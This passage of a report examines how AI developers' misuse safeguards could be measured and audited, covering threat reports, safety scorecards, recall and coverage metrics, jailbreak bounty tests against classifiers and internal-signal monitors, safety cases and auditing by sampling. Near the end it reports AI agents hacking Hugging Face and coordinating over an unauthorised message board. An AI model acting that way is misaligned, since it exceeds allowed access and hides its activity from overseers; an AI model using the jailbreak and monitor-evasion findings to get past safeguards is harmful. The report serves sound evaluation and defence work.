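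Anthropic has also published a more statistical study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study recorded 13,873 separate actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), highlights the study's finding that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

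That percentage is a share of 832 accounts, which Anthropic describes as a subset of those it banned, chosen because it had enough detail on them to assess the attackers' techniques. Investigators probably collect more detail on serious cases, so malware may be less common among banned hackers as a whole. Anthropic says its automated safeguards and investigators found every account in the dataset, so the data also exclude anyone who escaped detection.

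Anthropic concludes from the study that malicious users are applying AI to later and more complex stages of their attacks. That may well be true, and is what one would expect as models improve, but the apparent trend could also come partly from better detection of complex attacks. The study is a good guide to what detected attackers do, and Anthropic used it to update its classifiers, but it can't show what share of attackers the old classifiers missed.

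In an older report, Anthropic (2025) called its measures against misuse "generally effective". The claim comes without a success rate or a definition of "effective", so nobody outside the company could prove it right or wrong.

OpenAI's reports have the same form, but some include evidence of what happened after a ban. In October 2025, OpenAI described the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which again let the company see the operation's other work. These admissions make the reports more credible, but they also show that an operation can continue after a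 real and properly recorded ban.

### What the scorecards measure

Outside organisations have tried to turn all this paper into something easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew. Three of the six areas matter most for misuse:

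| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The current-harms grade comes closest to measuring what companies do in practice, because it includes four sets of benchmark results from the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers without a published safety framework, failed on risk assessment but beat Meta on current harms. Meta has a framework and came fourth overall. The comparison is imperfect because the grade also covers privacy, military work and responses to incidents, and the experts could weight these as they liked. Still, it suggests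 that reading a company's safety documents is a poor substitute for testing its models.

Most of the other indicators depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with weak safeguards from one that doesn't disclose its safeguards. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's questionnaire, which five of the nine did. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

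A high grade still has some value, because a company that publishes test results and lets outsiders test its models gives others a chance to find mistakes. But the difference between Anthropic's C+ and DeepSeek's F partly reflects how much each company has written down, and nobody knows how much of the difference this explains.

The second well-known scorecard measures only openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025)* scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford University (2025), the best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15, with IBM in first place. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has, which is the information most relevant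 to misuse.

Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM added indicators and made the criteria for several existing ones stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges the change but still regards individual drops, such as Meta's from 60 to 31, as real losses of transparency. That's plausible for a drop that large, though rescoring the 2024 documents under the new criteria would be a better test.

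In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, announced a newer ranking that focuses on safeguards (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). If the safeguards of leading models really differ a hundredfold, letter grades based mainly on documents hide large differences between them.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check those tools each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

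The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer meets that test if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only one might have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the test.

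*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched for the documents a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and job listings as an applicant would. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

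These numbers are consistent with widespread disobedience but don't prove it, because we don't know how many of the employers the law covered. If it covered 20, 18 reports would mean that 90% of them had published an audit. If it covered 300, the share would be 6%. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool didn't count. When the researchers followed up, 26 employers replied, and 23 of them said that the law didn't apply to them.

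The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city's whole job market. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Fixing these limitations would do little to solve the main problem, because even a larger search would not show how many employers should have published.

The reports that did appear were suspiciously favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 often prompts concern about discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. But auditors said in separate interviews that many hiring tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before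 the study began. Employers had good reason to remove such reports, which might help a rejected applicant sue for far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

Enforcement didn't make up for the missing information. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that the department received two complaints in two years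 and found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid the worst of this. Computing power and revenue are more objective tests than whether software "substantially" assists a recruiter, although outsiders usually can't measure how much computing power went into a model. There are also few enough frontier developers for a journalist to check each one's website, and New York's public list of companies that have filed will help too.

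Developers still have plenty of discretion over what they publish. A company sets its own thresholds for danger, judges which redactions are necessary, and decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If California's annual summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or a company interpreted the definition narrowly.

### The case for disclosure

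Even so, requiring disclosure adds little work for the leading developers, which were already writing most of these documents before any law required them. It also suits a technology that changes quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

A published promise also gives critics something to check. By comparing old and new texts, the Future of Life Institute showed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. That's a fair reading, but outsiders could notice the change only because the pledges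 had been published. SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Documents can even prove that a safeguard is badly designed. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. Readers can tell without an inspection that such thresholds won't stop a release. The reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group.

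False statements can be expensive, as Facebook's $100 million settlement with the SEC showed. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It also protects employees responsible for such risks who report violations, including false published claims, to the state's attorney general. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and its maximum penalty is $1 million, a hundredth of what Facebook paid, which weakens the deterrent. It doesn't cover lies about more ordinary misuse, such as fraud, though general consumer protection law may.

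Perhaps the best argument for disclosure is that it helps lawmakers write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait too long. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Several people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well but aren't all disinterested. The paper doesn't treat disclosure as sufficient, and it calls for California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

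### When every sentence is true

The stronger objection to relying on disclosure alone is that even an accurate report can leave out how much misuse a company fails to stop. Suppose two developers' models attract people planning fraud. Developer A has 1,000 such users, Developer B has 9,000, and each bans 900 of them. Both companies publish the same report, which states that a classifier scans conversations, trained staff review the flagged accounts, and the company banned 900 accounts for fraud in the past six months.

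Every sentence in the reports is true for both companies, but A catches 90% of the fraudsters and B catches 10%. A scorecard based on the reports would give both the same grade. If B then hired more reviewers and doubled its bans to 1,800, its report would look better than A's because it would list twice as many bans, even though 7,200 fraudsters would still be using B's model.

More detail wouldn't necessarily help. If B published its review manual, readers still wouldn't know whether reviewers followed it when they were tired or busy. B could publish accurate case studies of its ten best investigations without revealing how typical they were. A table of refusal rates from tests before release would show how the model answered the company's own test questions, but not how it handles the new requests that fraudsters keep inventing. None of these documents would show whether a banned user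 gave up or opened an account with A.

B may not know that it missed 8,100 users, because they don't appear in its list of bans. A company that counts only the users it catches has no reason to suspect that there are others. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to take a random sample of the accounts that nobody flagged and review what those users had been doing.

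## Which measurements would show that misuse safeguards work?

Developer B, which banned 900 fraudsters and never noticed the other 8,100, needed to measure its recall, the share of harmful cases that a safeguard catches. Recall alone isn't enough to judge misuse prevention, because a company could catch every fraudster by blocking every customer, or report excellent recall for a filter that checks only half of its traffic. We need several measures together, and we need to know what the developer was trying to achieve.

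The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that companies start by turning their rules into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use by the kinds of attacker the company specifies. The company then lists the safeguards meant to meet the requirement, gathers evidence about them, plans regular retests, and explains in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The rewording matters because a company can prohibit attacks just by publishing a rule, but a test can show that it has failed to prevent them.

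Seven measures could supply most of the evidence:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Harmful cases caught ÷ all harmful cases, with the share of harmless cases flagged held constant | A correctly labelled sample of traffic, including traffic that nobody flagged |
| Coverage | Conversations the safeguard checks ÷ all conversations | Traffic counts for each product and type of customer |
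| Time to detection and to action | Time of first flag − time of first misuse; time of ban or referral − time of first flag | Logs and case files |
| Return rate | Banned people who come back within a set period ÷ all banned people | Links between old and new accounts |
| Effort to defeat | Hours of expert work before a safeguard fails | Records of paid attackers' attempts |
| Time to repair | Time when a fix passes a retest − time of the report | Flaw reports and retest results |
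| Cost to legitimate users | Legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests | A sample of blocked requests, broken down by type of user |

### 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. That makes 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, or 10,095 flags in all. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

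precision = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

The classifier rarely misjudges a conversation, but more than 99% of its flags are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

If the company's staff can review 2,000 flags a day and pick them at random, they will see about a fifth of the flags, and therefore about 19 of the 100 harmful conversations. The classifier has a recall of 95%, but the classifier and reviewers together have a recall of about 19%, and the company could truthfully publish the higher number.

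How misleading that would be depends on what happens after a flag. If the classifier blocks answers automatically, it stops 95 harmful conversations but also interrupts 10,000 harmless ones. If a person has to decide whether to ban the user or call the police, the 19% matters more. Reviewers should find more than 19 harmful conversations if they start with the highest-scoring flags, provided high scores correlate with harm.

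A developer can raise recall by flagging more conversations, so a fair comparison holds the false positive rate constant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did roughly this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which studied classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how well each resisted attack.

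A developer can also raise its measured recall by choosing the test cases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's investigators, and invented examples of misuse that the company had not seen in practice. This is a sensible way to check for known weaknesses, but recall on such a set doesn't estimate the share of all misuse that the monitor catches, because investigators can only supply cases they have found.

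### Estimating what nobody flagged

One way to estimate what Developer B missed is to read a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, because a sample can miss something rare. Statisticians ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample became unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if reviewers find no harm in n random conversations, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n, which is 0.03% for a sample of 10,000.

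For 10,000 clean conversations, that limit is 0.03%. At 10 million conversations a day, there could be up to 3,000 missed cases a day, although the example has only five. If the reviewers read 10,000 a day for a month and found nothing, the limit would fall to about 100 missed cases a day. A slower, more thorough AI model could review more conversations than people can, but someone would then have to measure what that model misses. Reviewers can also learn more from the same amount of reading if they oversample conversations that scored just below the threshold and adjust the totals to account for it.

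The same formula applies to attack tests, but only for requests drawn in the same way as the test set. If a safeguard stops all 300 harmful requests in a random test set, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. But attackers adapt, so the same safeguard could still fail nearly every time against someone who has found the right wording.

The other method compares two separate ways of finding misuse, and ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose a classifier finds 60 harmful accounts, reports from outside the company identify 40, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The classifier found half of the accounts that outsiders reported, so it may have found half of all harmful accounts:

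estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different accounts, which leaves about 40 that neither channel found.

This works only if the accounts one channel catches are no more likely than the rest to be caught by the other. In practice, both may catch the same careless users. Suppose another 300 harmful accounts belong to users so careful that neither channel notices them. The lists and the estimate of 120 would not change, but the true total would be 420. A company could lower its estimate by comparing two classifiers that look for the same signs, since a larger overlap gives a smaller estimate. It would learn more by comparing a classifier with reports from banks or the police, who may hear about a fraud from its victims without seeing the chat.

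### Traffic that escapes the safeguard

If a classifier with 95% recall checks 60% of conversations, and misuse is spread evenly across conversations, it catches 57% of all misuse. It probably catches less in practice, because anyone who discovers the unchecked 40% has a reason to move there.

A company may offer the same model through a chat app, a service for software developers and another firm's cloud platform, each with different safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that AI companies publish results for each major way they offer a model, instead of one result per model.

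OpenAI discloses a gap of this sort in a related system, which monitors GPT-6 Astra for actions its user did not authorise. The system does not run on one of the company's developer interfaces. On another, it checks some requests one at a time but cannot link them into a full history. OpenAI says its separate misuse monitor scans all conversations, but it looks for biological, chemical and cyber threats. Other safeguards have to protect against fraud or plans for a shooting, so coverage should be broken down by type of harm as well as by product.

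The easiest way for a company to inflate coverage is to leave some conversations out of the total, such as those it has agreed not to store for business customers. It can also count a conversation as covered when only the most basic check has run on it.

### How long misuse lasts, and who comes back

Speed has two parts, the time from the first misuse to the first flag (time to detection) and the time from that flag to a ban, referral or other response (time to action). A developer with good classifiers but too few reviewers will detect misuse quickly but act on it slowly, so one combined figure would hide where the problem is.

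An average detection time can mislead. If a company catches nine operations within an hour and a tenth after 60 days, the median is still under an hour, even though the tenth operation may have done most of the damage. Misuse that nobody detects has no detection time and is left out of the statistics, so a company that misses every patient, careful operation can still report fast detection. A company can also measure from the first flag instead of the first misuse, which leaves out the weeks when the misuse went undetected. To correct for this, investigators can search each banned account's history for the first misuse, or testers can start simulated misuse at a known time and see how long the company takes to notice.

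Return rates have a similar flaw. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people and 300 come back, but it recognises only 60 of them. It will report a return rate of 6% when the real rate is 30%. If it gets better at spotting returners and recognises 200, its reported rate rises to 20% and its performance appears to have got worse.

Testers can also help estimate how many banned users return. If the company bans 50 testers, all 50 come back and it recognises ten, it catches about 20% of returners. If it has also recognised 60 real users who came back after a ban, dividing 60 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 300 returners. That estimate is probably too low, because testers have to stay within the law and criminals are therefore likely to hide better.

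### 1,736 hours of attack

A sensible measure of a safeguard is how much effort it takes to defeat, since nobody expects one to withstand unlimited effort. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's safeguards on many harmful questions. Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to testers who could find one.

The testers had to obtain detailed answers to eight questions related to weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with what the same model would write without safeguards, and counted the answer as harmful if it was at least half as detailed. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk flaw. The testers tried four successive systems:

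| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
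| A check on the model's internal signals, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the last system, a check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a classifier for closer examination. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it affect users. The first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

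Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. This is a large and well-documented test for the field, and the drop in computing overhead is clear. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it rests on very few flaws. If the newest system were as weak as the oldest, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

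The result also depends on who is attacking. The paid testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions for the third system either, but experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools. A popular service could also face more than 1,736 hours of attacks in a single evening if 1,000 people each spent two hours trying to break it, although most of them would have less skill.

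A developer that wanted a better score could pay smaller rewards, hire less experienced testers or set a stricter definition of a successful attack. Under the definition used here, an attack that worked perfectly on five questions would not count as high-risk. Rates per attempt are especially easy to improve, because thousands of hopeless attempts lower the rate without testing anything.

OpenAI measures its own effort to find jailbreaks partly in computing time. One portion of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 hours on a standard type of chip, not counting the time used by the attacking programs. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. Four private testing companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The 200,000 hours don't measure how hard an attacker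 would have to work. A developer could check how good a search is by leaving a known weakness in a test copy of the model and timing how long the searchers take to find it.

### Turning hours into risk

Thirty hours of effort would discourage a bored teenager but perhaps not someone who has spent months planning an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use hours of effort to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

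Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need to cause harm. Testers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester has gotten answered against the time spent.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning the testers would leave them little time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the testers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the company would have banned them. A second group of testers tries to get back in after a ban, which shows how large the penalty should be. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

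The results go into a model of how attackers behave. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. In this model, safeguards delay attackers. If an attacker would need ten days to get all the answers from an unprotected AI model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20, the attacker's chance of success after 30 days is the same as it would be after ten days without safeguards.

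An invented example shows why the delay matters. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of succeeding without AI and a 5% chance with a full set of answers. All ten would spend 10 days, but only four would keep going for 30.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 × 1% = 0.10 | – |
| Unprotected model | 10 × 5% = 0.50 | 0.40 |
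| Protected model | 4 × 5% + 6 × 1% = 0.26 | 0.16 |

In this case the safeguards remove 60% of the added risk, even though each can be beaten in 20 days. The developer would multiply these figures by the expected damage and compare the result with a limit it had set in advance.

Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is projected to reach the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a month was fast enough. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and they stress that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

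They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although more people might try if an AI model is more capable. A developer can compensate with cautious assumptions, but overly cautious ones will keep causing false alarms. The method works for an attack that takes months and many answers from a chatbot, but it would have been little use before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because a person with a gun needs few answers, if any.

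The estimate is still worth making, because the developer has to write down its assumptions to produce it. Critics can then dispute a specific claim, such as that six people in ten would give up, instead of a phrase like "generally effective" that is too vague to dispute.

### Fixing a reported flaw

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

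The repair therefore took at least 18 days, and longer if Anthropic knew of the flaw before the government's order. But people could exploit the flaw for only about three days before the suspension. Developers should report both the repair time and the exposure time, because a slow repair is less dangerous when the company restricts access quickly.

The 99% figure applies to the technique Amazon reported. A company can close a case quickly by blocking one method while slight variations still work, so a retest should include variations the repair team hasn't seen. It should also include harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more of them during ordinary coding.

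Anthropic also argued that the flaw was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company had rejected another claimed jailbreak a few days after the launch. Such disputes make a count of flaws nearly useless, since a hundred trivial flaws may matter less than one that works on everything.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, with "critical" as the highest level. A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of its scores for how much it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Scorers may raise the level if the total seems to underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it.

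With a common scale, a developer could publish repair times for each level, and readers could see whether it fixes the most dangerous flaws first. Readers would also need to know who does the scoring. A flaw drops to the bottom of the scale if other tools give an attacker the same help, so a developer can improve its record by arguing that rival models are just as dangerous. Readers would also need to check which levels a claim covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which leaves open whether it has found any at the next level down.

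### What safeguards cost honest users

Safeguards also fail when they block too much, which mainly affects people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, an overall refusal rate of only 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If all of these fell on biologists who had 50,000 conversations between them, the safeguard would block a tenth of those conversations. Developers should therefore report refusal rates for the affected professions as well as for all users.

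When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. More than 95% of all sessions had no such switch, according to a launch statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but an average over all sessions doesn't show how often biologists were switched. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Professional work in areas such as virology still goes to the less capable model.

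An 85% cut is an improvement only if the classifier still catches what it should. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but a reader would need the recall before and after the change to judge how much detection was lost, if any.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how OpenAI's models respond to harmful and harmless requests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the extra blocked answers were, and SecureBio has noted that answers which get through can vary a lot in risk.

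Companies can understate how often safeguards hinder legitimate users by counting only outright refusals and leaving out vague answers or switches to a weaker model. Counting appeals would also miss many cases, because many users will rephrase the question or go elsewhere instead.

### When the measure becomes the target

Developers more often publish numbers that are easier to collect:

| Common evidence | How it can improve while protection doesn't | What to measure instead |
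|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | The service grows, or staff ban more people by mistake | Recall and return rate |
| Policies published | The company writes another policy | Coverage, for each product and type of harm |
| Staff trained | Staff take the course but have no time to review most flags | Share of flags reviewed, and errors on cases with known answers |
| Refusals on a public test set | The developer trains the model on the questions | Refusals of new requests at a fixed false positive rate |

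The better measures would also become less reliable if companies' reputations came to depend on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to steer policy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat are an example, but the law can apply even when nobody lies. If managers reward reviewers for closing cases within an hour, the reviewers will meet that target, but some will do so by reading less carefully.

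Refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts are particularly likely to mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the new model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology prompts, the system card gives 97.3% and 5.8%. These gaps exaggerate the progress, because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs instructed to break its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the model in real use, so the figures don't show how often an attack on the whole system would succeed.

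OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it harder for the model to pass by recalling training examples. In another test, attackers changed their approach in response to the model's answers, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is much stricter than scoring each attempt separately, because a model that refused 91.5% of independent attempts would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time.

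Such held-out tests, which a developer keeps away from training, are the usual remedy for Goodhart's law, but they become less reliable with reuse. Each time the developer sees the results and changes the model, the developer learns a little about the test, even if nobody trains on the questions. OpenAI had a related problem when measuring Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Tests of safeguards need new cases too. Rerunning old jailbreaks, as OpenAI also does, can show that repaired flaws have stayed repaired, but not how the model will handle new jailbreaks.

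Tests also need repeating because safeguards change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on the organization's test can change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards. A developer that knew the date of a test could tighten its filters for the test, then loosen them when customers complained.

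Rotating the measures makes that harder. A developer could record all seven throughout the year and learn only afterwards which two or three someone will check in depth, so it couldn't safely neglect any of them. It also helps to publish measures in pairs where improving one can worsen the other, such as recall and wrongful refusals, or the speed of bans and the share overturned on appeal. Rotation makes results from different years harder to compare, but keeping one or two measures the same every year, with new test cases each time, would preserve some of the trend.

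## How should an outside auditor test the safeguards?

A developer could calculate all seven measures itself, but outsiders would then have to trust both its choice of cases and its arithmetic. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that outside evaluators are getting more chances to check, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them. The title of an article from Brookings, an American think tank, is a useful warning: *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Key AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, but someone still has to make sure the results are useful.

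An auditor with a desk in the company's office and a login to its systems can still learn only what the staff choose to show. To get evidence, the auditor has to use that access to check specific claims in ways that could prove them wrong. This involves deciding which claims to test, tracing a sample of cases through the company's records, repeating some of the company's tests, planting cases with known answers, running covert tests, interviewing staff in private, and returning to check whether problems were fixed.

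### Turning a claim into a test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking exactly what a company claims, what someone tested, and whether the two match. The paper is for policymakers faced with inflated claims about what AI can do, but its questions work just as well for safeguards.

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to fail a test. A developer's claim that trained staff review accounts flagged for violence would be true even if they reviewed only half of the accounts, a month late. A better version is "from January to June, staff reviewed at least 95% of accounts flagged for violence, on every product, within 24 hours". Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Otherwise, auditors who find that staff reviewed only 80% may be tempted to count that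 as a pass.

The auditor also lists the products and model versions that the claim should cover. A developer may have preview versions for partners and special versions for large customers, and a good result for the public chatbot can mislead people about the others. If the company has made no claim about an important safeguard, the auditor should add one, since PwC's assessment of Facebook showed the risk of letting managers decide what to check.

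### Following 100 flags through the company

The company then provides a complete list of the accounts flagged in those six months, and the auditor picks 100 at random. Staff shouldn't do the picking, because even honest people tend to pull out the tidy files. The auditor follows each account through the logs and tickets to its outcome. An invented result might look like this:

| Stage | Record | Accounts |
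|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the account | Classifier log | 100 |
| The system opens a case | Ticket | 97 |
| A person reads the conversations within 24 hours | Log of who opened which file | 68 |
| The reviewer recommends a ban | Case file | 21 |
| A manager approves the ban | Case file | 15 |
| The account closes | Account record | 14 |

The claim of 95% has failed, because with a random sample of this size, the true share of timely reviews is probably between 58% and 77%. The auditor would also want to read the managers' reasons for rejecting six recommendations and find out why one approved ban never took effect. They would also want to check the file-opening log, because a reviewer who closed a 40-page conversation after four seconds didn't read it, even if the ticket is marked as reviewed.

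The auditor also takes cases known from other sources, such as user complaints or police requests, and looks for them in the company's records. This can reveal cases missing from the company's list, which a sample drawn from that list can't.

METR used a similar check when it investigated how AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that set's limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's name, including some from the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript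 where each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

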